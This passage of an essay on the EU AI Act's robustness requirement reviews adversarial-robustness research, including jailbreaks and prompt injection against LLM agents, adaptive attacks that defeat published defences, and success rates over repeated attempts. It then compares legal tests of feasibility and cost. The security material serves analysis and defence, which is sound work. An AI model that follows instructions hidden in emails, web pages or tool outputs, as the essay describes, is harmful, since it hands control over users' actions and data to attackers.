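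This proof assumes that inputs are spread throughout the space of possible inputs. Photographs aren't, since almost every random combination of pixels looks like static. The result helps explain why robustness is difficult when inputs contain thousands of numbers, but it does not prove that a pedestrian detector must be easy to fool.

Hardness results concern how much computation it takes to find a robust model or check that a model is robust. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues showed in 2019 that for some specially constructed tasks, a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class can find it. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that checking whether a common type of neural network has a given property is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no method can check every such network quickly, though checking a particular one may be quick.

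Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved in 2023 that if a language model has any tendency towards a behaviour, a long enough input can bring it out. They assume that the unwanted tendency is a distinguishable component of the model. The theorem does not cover systems that cap input length or use a separate program to block certain actions.

A provider who argues in court that robustness is provably impossible would have to show that the proof's assumptions hold for its own system.

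### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether a gain in robustness has to cost accuracy, as it does with defence B at the crossing.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be inherent in the data. In their example, a classifier must sort inputs into two classes using one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many faint clues, which together are almost always right. An attacker can reverse the faint clues with a small change to the input but cannot reverse the strong one. After an attack, an input from class 1 with a correct strong clue looks exactly like an ordinary input from class 2 with a misleading strong clue. The classifier must give both inputs the same label, so if it classifies the attacked one correctly, it misclassifies the ordinary one.

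If *p* is the reliability of the strong clue and *e* is the error rate on unaltered inputs, robust accuracy is at most *e* × *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 95% and *e* = 1%, the limit is 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 with measurements of real image collections. Images from different classes differed by more than twice the largest change an attacker was allowed to make, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must exist, even if nobody knows how to train it. In 2022, Tianyu Pang and colleagues added that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes partly from how researchers define robustness. The usual definition requires a classifier to give the same answer for every permitted change to an image, even when the change alters the correct answer.

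Bunzel compared the 186 defended models with undefended ones and found that none was as accurate on unaltered images as the best undefended model. The average gap ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the test. Some of that gap arises because the best undefended models also have better designs. Against undefended models of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points, and only two defended models were more accurate, each by less than half a point. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

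Bunzel's results support a provider's claim that adversarial training reduces accuracy today, but the reduction varies so widely that the provider would have to measure it on its own system. The results do not refute Yang and colleagues, because a gap between existing models doesn't prove that a better model can't exist.

### Language models and agents

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. An agent is a system that lets such a model act, for example by opening web pages or sending emails. Attackers exploit these systems in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model processes, as the applicant in the recruitment example did with white text in a CV.

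In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attacks came from automated searches with plenty of computing power and from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. The table gives the results for each type of design.

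| Design | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95%, against as little as 1% for a fixed set of attacks |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for a fixed set |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
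| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker does not know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% once the attacker knows how it works |

On a selection of these defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A provider that relies only on automated tests can therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself and did not tightly limit the attacker's resources, so a company that combines several defences and blocks suspicious accounts may do better against ordinary criminals. The researchers also found filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of old attacks is now very weak evidence of robustness.

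The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar result for commercial products. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. In the system card for its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic likewise called breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

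### How the rate changes with the number of attempts

System cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, now include success rates for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives those for Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

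| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | the same, with safeguards | | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | | 5.5% after 15 |
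| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | | 2.0% after 15 |

If attempts were independent, the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, using the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate for one attempt and *n* is the number of attempts. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker soon succeeds on those and keeps failing on the rest. An attacker who learns from each failure could instead succeed more often than the formula predicts. A provider therefore can't calculate the rate for a hundred attempts from the rate for one, and has to test the number of attempts its threat model allows.

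The latest models do much better. Opus 5's browser agent resisted the attacks in all 129 test scenarios, though this is weaker evidence about other scenarios. Even if the 129 were a random sample of all attacks, a model with a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still pass them all about one time in twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for injections hidden in outside content.

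A model's resilience also depends on how an attack reaches it. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through the chat window, but on 3.77% of attacks through tools and outside content. If a provider published only the lower figure, it would be accurate for chat but would mislead readers about how well the model resists attacks when used as an agent.

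### Whether anyone can fully prevent prompt injection

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely. He compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model doesn't separate them, because it only predicts what comes next from all the text it receives. He advised developers to limit what the system can do after a successful attack, and not to use a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

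Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams. The company expected to reduce the risk over time but said guarantees were difficult to give.

The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 suggests that this may have changed for browsers, and a rate of zero in 129 scenarios is much better than most specialists expected in 2025. The two earlier statements are about guarantees against every attack, so this result does not contradict them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, considers the difference between a good test result and a guarantee essential. He argues that the standard protection against SQL injection stops all such attacks when used correctly, and that databases would be unsafe if it stopped only 99%, because an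 attacker could keep looking for the remaining 1%.

Developers can get firmer guarantees by restricting the system around the model. David C recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing material from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email can't send money, whatever the email contains. The model may still write a false summary, so the guarantee covers the forbidden actions but not the accuracy of the output.

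### Why the attack surface changes

New tools can make a robustness figure out of date even if the model itself doesn't change, as the difference between Opus 4.6's two settings illustrates. If a provider connects an existing model to a payment service, an attacker who could previously get only a wrong answer may be able to get money.

New kinds of input have a similar effect. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page as places where its browser agent may encounter hostile instructions. *Auto-ART* also cites research that found systematic weaknesses in agents that process images as well as text. If the city let the crossing receive signals from pedestrians' phones, attackers could send false signals without going near the kerb.

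AI also makes attacks easier. OpenAI trained a language model to look for prompt injections, and it found strategies that human testers had not. OpenAI expects this automated attacker to improve as its models do. The company has an advantage over outsiders because it can inspect the agent's internal reasoning, but outsiders have capable models too. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which is publicly available, will search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps attackers as much as programmers who want to fix them.

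Finally, attackers learn how defences work, and this knowledge made MELON easier to beat. They may even find clues in the instructions for use, so a threat model in which the attacker knows nothing about the defence will rarely stay realistic for long.

### Levels that researchers have and have not shown

| Threat model | Shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel, by an attacker who knows the model | about 74% robust accuracy on tiny pictures, in tests | the 90% that researchers estimate for people |
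| Changes below a fixed total length | proofs for individual images, with a loss of accuracy | proofs of this kind for large printed patterns |
| Prompt injection in fixed test scenarios | success rates from 0% to about 4% for recent models | the same rates for new tools and new attacks |
| Prompt injection by a skilled attacker with many attempts | higher costs for the attacker, and firm limits on what an agent can do | a general-purpose agent that nobody can manipulate |

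These levels don't show whether 5% or 3% was possible at the crossing, because the tests used other systems and other threat models. To find out, the provider would have to test defences A, B and C on its own cameras with adaptive attacks. The 3% for defence C is the most doubtful figure, because it was tested only in the paper that proposed the defence, and MetaSecAlign's 2% rose to 96% when outsiders designed the attack.

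## Possible as technically feasible, whatever the cost

On the strictest ordinary reading, "as resilient as possible" requires the provider to take every measure that existing knowledge and means allow, whatever the cost. Lawyers call this test technical feasibility. A provider that installed defence A at the crossing would be in breach because defence B was available, even though B costs €9 million a year more.

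The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so no court has read Article 15 this way. But courts and regulators have argued for decades about whether "possible", "practicable" and "feasible" in other safety laws allow cost to be considered. The EU Court came closest to answering this in a case about British workplaces.

### Commission v United Kingdom

The EU's 1989 Framework Directive on safety at work requires employers to ensure their workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes almost the same duty, but only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breaching the British duty is a crime, but an employer can escape conviction by proving that the missing precaution would have required money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the risk.

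The European Commission objected to the British clause in 1997 and sued in 2005. According to the European Court of Justice's judgment, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission accepted that no employer can provide an absolutely safe workplace but argued that the employer must answer for any harm that occurs there. The only exceptions were those in Article 5(4) of the directive, such as exceptional events whose consequences nobody could have avoided despite all due care. The Commission relied on recital 13, under which safety at work "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". It also pointed out that early directives had contained the words "reasonably practicable" and later ones had dropped them. A Council working party, it added, had refused a British and Irish request to put them back.

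The United Kingdom replied that the directive requires preventive measures and does not guarantee a result. Articles 6 to 12 describe those measures, and proportionality limits them. The United Kingdom added that British courts apply the clause objectively and ignore the employer's own financial position.

The British government also feared that its judges, who apply statutes literally, would read an unqualified duty as a demand for zero risk. In Agence Europe's *Commission's arguments against United Kingdom on health and safety at work* (2007), a government spokesman gave the example of an employee who ignores a warning sign, breaks down a locked door, climbs onto a flat roof and falls off. The employer has done everything reasonable but has not eliminated the risk.

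### The Advocate General's opinion

In difficult cases, an Advocate General, who is an independent member of the EU Court, publishes a non-binding opinion before the judges decide. In January 2007 Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi recommended dismissing the action. In its case, the Commission assumed that employers are liable even without fault, but he found no such rule in the directive.

He then added a short fallback, in case the judges thought the Commission was also attacking the British clause for reducing the amount of safety that employers owe. On that point he would have ruled against the United Kingdom, for these reasons:

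1. The employer must take whatever measures are necessary to ensure safety.
2. This means preventing or reducing all foreseeable risks as far as possible, in the light of technical progress.
3. The criterion is therefore "whether it is, objectively speaking, technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk", in the English text that McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, quotes.
4. The British clause makes courts weigh costs even when the employer could have eliminated the risk.
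5. The directive puts the protection of workers before financial interests, so it does not permit that weighing, even if employers rarely benefit from it.

In moving from step 2 to step 3, Mengozzi treated "as far as possible" and "technically feasible" as the same test. If the EU Court did the same for the AI Act, the different wording of Articles 9 and 15 would make no difference, and cost would be irrelevant under both. His test covers only foreseeable risks, though, and he said expressly that employers need not provide a workplace free of all risk.

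Laurent Vogel, a researcher at the European trade unions' institute, supported this conclusion but found the reasoning thin. In *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive* (HESA Newsletter, 2007), he complained that Mengozzi had reached the main issue only at the end and settled it in a few paragraphs. Vogel also objected to the British clause on moral grounds. A manager may decide that a machine's occasional faulty parts cost less than repairing the machine, he wrote, but applying the same logic to workers means putting a price on a life.

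### What the Court decided

In June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the action. It first agreed with Mengozzi that the directive does not require liability without fault. It then considered whether the British clause reduced the employer's duty. Mengozzi would have upheld the Commission's complaint on that point.

The Commission had weakened its case by conceding that the duty does not demand zero risk, and that an employer may find some risks so small that no precaution is necessary. The judges found that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the duty did require, apart from liability after an accident, so they could not tell whether "reasonably practicable" fell short of the duty. In this kind of action the Commission has to prove the infringement, and it had not done so.

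People drew very different conclusions from the judgment. Britain's Health and Safety Executive announced that the Court had "upheld" a key element of British law. According to ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007), a notice from the trade unions' institute, the Court had accepted that financial considerations can limit the employer's duty. The judgment doesn't go that far, because the Court found only that the Commission had failed to prove its case.

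The EU Court neither adopted nor rejected Mengozzi's test, though the judges had it before them and examined the complaint it was meant for. McDonald, a barrister who called Mengozzi's opinion "highly persuasive", was therefore too confident in expecting the Court to accept the test if the Commission ever brought a better-argued case. Stewart's reading in *The Oracle has spoken* (2007) is more accurate. He took the judgment to impose a duty to take particular measures, but not to guarantee the result, and thought it left open what "reasonably practicable" means in British regulations based on EU directives.

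The opinion therefore gives a victim's lawyer an argument about Article 15, but no precedent. The argument is also weaker there than in workplace law, because the AI Act has no recital like recital 13 and counts innovation among its aims. The EU Court avoided the issue last time by finding that the Commission had failed to prove an infringement. But a dispute about Article 15 would most likely reach it as a national court's question about what the words mean, which it can't answer that way.

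### "Practicable" in Britain and "feasible" in the United States

Some older British safety laws set a stricter standard than "reasonably practicable". They required all "practicable" measures, and an employer could not argue in its defence that a precaution was too expensive.

*Adsett v K and L Steelfounders and Engineers* (1953) shows that a duty to take all practicable measures is still limited by what is known at the time. A foundry worker developed a lung disease from dust and sued under the Factories Act 1937, which required all practicable measures against dust. His employer had since installed equipment to extract it. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because a measure is practicable only if it is possible with current knowledge, and nobody had known of this solution in time to protect him. Even plain "practicable" therefore means less than "physically possible", since the extractor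 would have worked years earlier if someone had thought of it.

The US Supreme Court gave "feasible" a similar meaning in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v Donovan* (1981). The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the government to set limits on toxic substances that protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". The responsible agency had set limits for cotton dust, which causes brown lung disease, and estimated that compliance would cost the industry $656.5 million. Textile companies argued that the agency first had to show that the benefits justified the costs.

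The majority disagreed. Justice William Brennan relied on the dictionary definition of "feasible" as capable of being done. He wrote that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. An agency that weighed them again could reach a different balance from the statute's.

Cost still matters under this approach, but only when it threatens the survival of an industry. Nobody compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit. The agency understood "feasible" to include economic feasibility, and had found that the industry as a whole would stay profitable and competitive even if some weak firms closed. The Supreme Court accepted this finding without settling how much economic damage would make a limit infeasible.

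The agency also expected some workers to develop symptoms under the cotton dust limit it chose, but it rejected a stricter limit because the mills' technology could not meet it. Still, the mills knew the numerical limit in advance, whereas Article 15 leaves each provider to work out what is feasible and find out later whether an authority agrees.

### "As far as possible" in medical-device law

For more than thirty years, EU medical-device law has used nearly the same words as Article 15. *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* required manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" through safe design. It did not define the phrase, but according to one of its recitals, readers should take account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection.

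Manufacturers relied on the risk-management standard ISO 14971, which let them reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" and so consider cost. The Commission formally objected in 2010. A new European edition, EN ISO 14971:2012, replaced the old one on 31 July 2012, according to *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2013), a position paper by Team-NB, the association of notified bodies. The main text stayed the same, but new annexes listed seven points on which it fell short of the directive.

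The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) quotes two of these points that together nearly make technical feasibility the only test. Manufacturers had to reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". They also had to apply every available type of risk control, even after the first had made the risk acceptable, unless the others did not improve safety.

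The group, made up of inspectors and industry representatives, objected that a strict interpretation gave manufacturers no point at which to stop and could make devices unaffordable. It also argued that the annexes contradicted the directive's recital. It proposed letting manufacturers stop once they had met a recognised standard or, where none existed, matched the state of the art. The Commission did not accept the paper, and several of the people who wrote it worked for device makers with an interest in a less strict rule. Still, the annexes recorded only the Commission's opinion, and the recital was a good reason to doubt it.

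The strict rule also did not stop companies from considering cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) cites a trade publication that advised manufacturers to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. This is one piece of advice, and it doesn't show how many companies followed it. But an AI provider would have the same incentive to leave cost out of the file the authority reads.

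*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which replaced the directive, added a definition of the phrase. Reducing risks "as far as possible" now means reducing them as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Fraser and Bello y Villarino give an example from the guidance on the standard, an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. With less power, the unit would accidentally burn fewer patients, but below a certain level it would no longer cut. The manufacturer does not have to lower the power that far, because the loss of benefit would outweigh the reduction in risk.

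The definition does not mention money. In O'Leary's *14971 and AFAP* (2023), a post on a professional forum, a quality engineer explained that "practicable" in the old standard had a technical and an economic component, and that "as far as possible" has only the technical one. The regulation describes the comparison of benefit and risk in terms of the device's use for its intended purpose. This leaves a manufacturer little room to argue that a device nobody can afford benefits nobody, because patients who never receive the device never use it.

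### The crossing that stops all traffic

An AI system can become useless in the same way as the electrosurgical unit. Suppose the provider programs the crossing to show cars a permanent red light. No printed pattern can then give them a green light too early, and this costs the provider almost nothing. If "possible" means only "technically feasible", this is the most resilient crossing anyone can build, and every crossing that lets cars through fails the requirement. A language model that refuses every request is also immune to prompt injection.

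No court would require this, for reasons found in the AI Act itself. Resilience means keeping something working, and a crossing that never lets cars through is only half working. Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as robustness, and Article 8(1) requires providers to take the system's intended purpose into account. "As resilient as possible" must therefore mean as resilient as a system with that purpose can be.

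A provider can rule out a defence through its wording of the intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use specified in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If the provider describes the crossing as one that "protects pedestrians without ever stopping cars needlessly", it rules out defence B by definition. If an agent's purpose is "to carry out any request received by email", the provider cannot forbid payments requested by strangers, although forbidding them is one of the few firm protections against prompt injection. A court would have to describe the function more generally, for example as getting people and cars safely across a junction. It could then treat needless stops as a disadvantage of B without concluding that B is impossible.

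The benefit-risk ratio would not solve this problem by itself. Suppose a crossing has a benefit of 100 and a risk of 20, on some agreed scale, for a ratio of 5. A design that halves the benefit and removes three quarters of the risk has a ratio of 50 to 5, or 10. A literal reader would require this change because it improves the ratio, and then perhaps another that halves the benefit again. Medical regulators don't calculate this way, since they treat the ratio as an overall judgement. But a different sentence in the European Union's 2017 regulation most clearly rules out the useless device, by requiring that devices "shall achieve the performance intended by their manufacturer".

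### Adding defences without end

Once the function is fixed, the provider still needs to know when to stop adding measures. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino observe, a provider can always add another measure that reduces risk.

Suppose the provider of the crossing can add detectors to defence A, each made by a different company. Every extra detector costs €1 million a year and halves the attack success rate, so with *n* of them the rate is

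8% × (1/2)ⁿ

The first detector removes 4 percentage points of risk, and the tenth removes about 0.008 points for the same price. The risk never reaches zero, so a standard that ignores cost always requires another detector.

The medical-device definition can stop the series if the detectors have side effects. Assume that each one makes the crossing stop cars needlessly in another 0.5% of light cycles, and that the city considers one percentage point of missed pedestrians as bad as ten points of needless stops. The *n*th detector is then worthwhile as long as

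10 × 8 × (1/2)ⁿ ≥ 0.5

This holds up to *n* = 7. An eighth detector would do more harm than good. If the city gave missed pedestrians ten times as much weight, the stopping point would be ten detectors instead of seven. So it depends on a value judgement, though only weakly in this example.

Real detectors would probably do less well, because an attacker who knows all of them can look for one pattern that fools them all. Each detector also adds software for attackers to target. At some point another layer may make the crossing less secure, and even the 2012 annexes did not require measures that fail to improve safety.

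The definition does not exclude measures whose only drawback is expense. The city could post a guard at every crossing, day and night, to remove suspicious patterns. This would take four or five full-time employees per crossing, but it would delay no cars and would improve the benefit-risk ratio. Article 15(4) mentions organisational as well as technical measures, so the provider could not dismiss the guard as irrelevant to resilience. If cost is no excuse, the provider would have to make the guard a condition of using the system, even though the guard could operate the lights by hand without it.

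Computing power raises the same problem inside the model. A company could buy the hardware for the 30,000 classifier runs a second that randomised smoothing would need at the crossing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that larger models and more data would keep adding robustness far beyond the computing power anyone has used so far. At some point, adding more would be impossible and not just too expensive, because the supply of chips is limited, but no engineer could say exactly where that point is. The line between a technical and an economic obstacle is usually clear for a factory guard rail, but much of what is technically feasible for an AI model depends on how much computing the provider will pay for.

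### Whether the AI Act can borrow the medical definition

Fraser and Bello y Villarino show that the Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9 closely followed the wording of the medical-device regulation, including "as far as possible", so a court could conclude that the phrase keeps its medical-device meaning. It would also be odd for the maker of an AI-based scanner to have to meet two different standards of "possible" for the same design.

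But the definition is worded to apply to "this Annex", and the drafters of the AI Act left it out when they copied the phrase. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing about drafts of the Act, took the omission as a sign that the Commission wanted a narrower meaning that disregarded lost benefits. The omission is weaker evidence about the Act as adopted, because the final Article 9 refers to technical feasibility and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. The omission may also have been an oversight.

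A more serious obstacle is that medical benefits and risks mostly concern the same person, so a patient may accept the risk of a burn for the sake of an operation. At the crossing, drivers save time while pedestrians bear the danger. When an AI system ranks job applicants, the employer benefits and a wrongly rejected applicant does not. A single ratio doesn't show who benefits and who bears the risk, and a court would have to decide whether one group's convenience can justify another group's risk.

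The required evidence also differs. A device manufacturer has to demonstrate a device's benefit in a clinical evaluation before selling it. The AI Act doesn't require proof that a high-risk system is beneficial, so an authority applying the ratio might have test results on risk but only the provider's advertising as evidence of benefit.

A court would therefore gain little from importing the definition. It can already find the rule that a system must keep its function in Articles 8 and 15, and the definition would not help it decide when a harmless measure is too expensive to require.

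### Defences A, B and C under this reading

Defence A fails the test because the provider could have bought B. The provider could still argue that B interferes with the crossing's function or creates dangers of its own.

That argument is worth considering because B protects people only while a pattern is up but stops cars needlessly all year. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians pass a pattern in a year, and the system misses 80 of them with A and 50 with B. If B also causes five needless stops a day, it prevents 30 misses a year but causes 1,825 needless stops, some of which involve hard braking. Whether B is safer overall depends on how often a missed pedestrian or a braking car leads to an injury, and the provider would need data on both.

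Defence C is harder to classify. Its inventors have published it, so it passes the test of current knowledge in *Adsett*. It could also count as available, even though it is not on sale. WorkSafe Victoria's *How WorkSafe applies the law in relation to Reasonably Practicable*, guidance from an Australian safety regulator, counts equipment as available if it is on the open market "or if it is feasible to manufacture it". But C has not been tested in a real crossing and against adaptive attacks. The strict reading would at least require the provider to test it, because the cost of a trial would be no excuse. If the trial succeeded, the provider would have to install C at any price.

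| Version of the test | Is A enough? | Is B enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility alone | no | only if C does not work in practice |
| "Feasible" as in *American Textile* | only if B would ruin the industry | only if C does not work or would ruin the industry |
| The medical-device definition | only if B's needless stops outweigh the 3 points of risk it removes | only if C does not work or has worse side effects than it prevents |

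The American version would rarely help this provider, because it protects an industry and not a company. If competitors could sell crossings with B and stay in business, B would be feasible even if this provider went bankrupt. But the city has no duty to buy. If it finds €10 million a year too much, it can keep its old push-button signals. Whether pedestrians are safer with those signals does not affect the result of a test that depends only on what the provider could have built.

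## Possible as far as the cost is reasonable

If an authority told the provider to post a guard at every crossing day and night, the provider would probably say this was impossible, meaning that it cost too much. People often use the word that way, and a court could too. "As resilient as possible" would then include an unwritten limit of reasonable cost.

The limit comes in two forms. Under an even balance, the provider must take a measure if it costs no more than the harm it prevents. Under gross disproportion, the British test, the provider must take the measure unless its cost far outweighs that harm. One formula covers both. The provider owes a measure if

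cost ≤ *D* × value of the harm prevented

The disproportion factor *D* is 1 for an even balance and higher for gross disproportion. With a factor of 3, the provider would have to spend up to €3 million to prevent €1 million of harm. One reason to favour safety in this way is that the provider saves the money while other people suffer the injuries.

### The British test

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the British advice charity CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to keep such roadways secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

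Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk and the risk is insignificant beside it. The court also said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost carries. UKOPA's guidance for pipeline operators, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), quotes this passage of the judgment.

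Asquith also called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". This makes it harder for a provider to use *Edwards* to bring cost into Article 15, which uses "possible" without "reasonably".

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has turned the test into guidance for its inspectors. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") explains that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Most real cases fall in between, and inspectors usually decide them by asking whether the employer follows recognised good practice. If a technology is too new to have any, they compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

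For difficult cases, HSE accepts a calculation in money. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives the rule as a ratio: an employer may leave out a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the disproportion factor. The best-known factors go back to HSE's evidence to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station:

| People at risk | Disproportion factor |
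|---|---|
| Workers | up to 3 |
| Members of the public, low risk | 2 |
| Members of the public, high risk | 10 |

HSE treats these as rules of thumb. It points out that the courts have never said which factors make a disproportion "gross", and it has no algorithm of its own for deciding this. It does not let an employer rely on such a calculation alone, or use one to justify doing less than existing good practice.

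### Sewage at Whitburn and in London

In the British workplace case, the EU Court left open whether a test of gross disproportion satisfies EU law, but five years later it compared costs with benefits itself. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 18 October 2012*, in case C-301/10, concerned British sewers that overflowed into the sea at Whitburn, in north-east England, and into the Thames. A 1991 directive required sewers to meet the standard of "best technical knowledge not entailing excessive costs". The United Kingdom argued that this standard allowed overflows even outside exceptional weather.

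The Court rejected that argument. It held that states must collect and treat all waste water under normal conditions, although the directive gives no figure. Because of the reference to cost, states do not have to meet obligations that are impossible or disproportionately costly. A court applies this limit by weighing the best technology and its cost against the benefits of a better system. But a state may invoke disproportionate cost only as an exception, and it must show that the conditions are met.

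The United Kingdom lost on Whitburn even though a study found that a larger tunnel, which would have reduced the overflows, would improve water quality by just 0.3%. The Court could not weigh the benefit against the cost because neither the parties nor the studies had provided a cost for the tunnel. In London, the government had already decided to build a 30-kilometre tunnel as part of works costing £4.4 billion, and the Court inferred from this decision that the cost was not disproportionate.

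Both findings would worry the provider of the crossing. If it rejects defence C as too expensive without estimating the price, it is in the same position as the United Kingdom at Whitburn. If it has decided to install defence B next year, the victim of an attack this year can cite that decision as evidence that B was affordable. A company might therefore avoid writing down its plans for better security.

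The judgment favours protection over savings by treating cost as an exception, though it does not use the word "gross". It is unlikely to lead to a European disproportion factor, because the Court said it had no power to put numbers on the directive's obligations.

The directive mentioned excessive cost only in its rules on sewers, yet the Court applied the same limit to treatment plants, calling it "inherent" in all the provisions that protect the environment. This helps providers a good deal, because a court could by the same reasoning find a cost limit in Article 15(4), which does not state one. The analogy is incomplete, since the directive did state the limit once, while Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act do not mention cost.

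### "Best" and "appropriate" in American law

American power plants draw in river water for cooling, and their intakes kill fish. The Clean Water Act requires these intakes to reflect the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". Closed-cycle cooling, which reuses the water, would have cut the deaths by up to 98%, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the cost for existing plants at $3.5 billion a year. It instead chose standards that cost $389 million a year and reduced the number of fish crushed against the intake screens by 80 to 95%.

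An appeals court ruled that the EPA could consider what the industry could afford, but could not compare costs with benefits. The Supreme Court majority disagreed in *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the "best" technology can be the one that produces a benefit most efficiently, even if another produces more of it. He added that "minimize" allows for different degrees of reduction, and that Congress had used plain language when it wanted the greatest feasible reduction in pollution, such as requiring the "elimination" of all discharges.

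The environmental groups had conceded that the law does not force plants to spend billions to save one more fish. Scalia replied that they had therefore accepted the principle of comparing cost with benefit. A court could give the same reply to a claimant who admits that Article 15 does not require a guard at every crossing.

Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the EPA could compare costs and benefits, but thought the law's sponsors had wanted to limit such comparisons. They feared that formal calculations would delay regulation and leave out whatever was hard to price. They also hoped that strict demands would force industry to develop cheaper technology. This second argument applies to defence B, whose price might fall well below €10 million if every provider had to buy it. A calculation at today's price leaves this effect out. Breyer also asked why the EPA had dropped its old test, which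 was close to the British one and let a plant refuse technology only if the cost was "wholly disproportionate" to the benefit.

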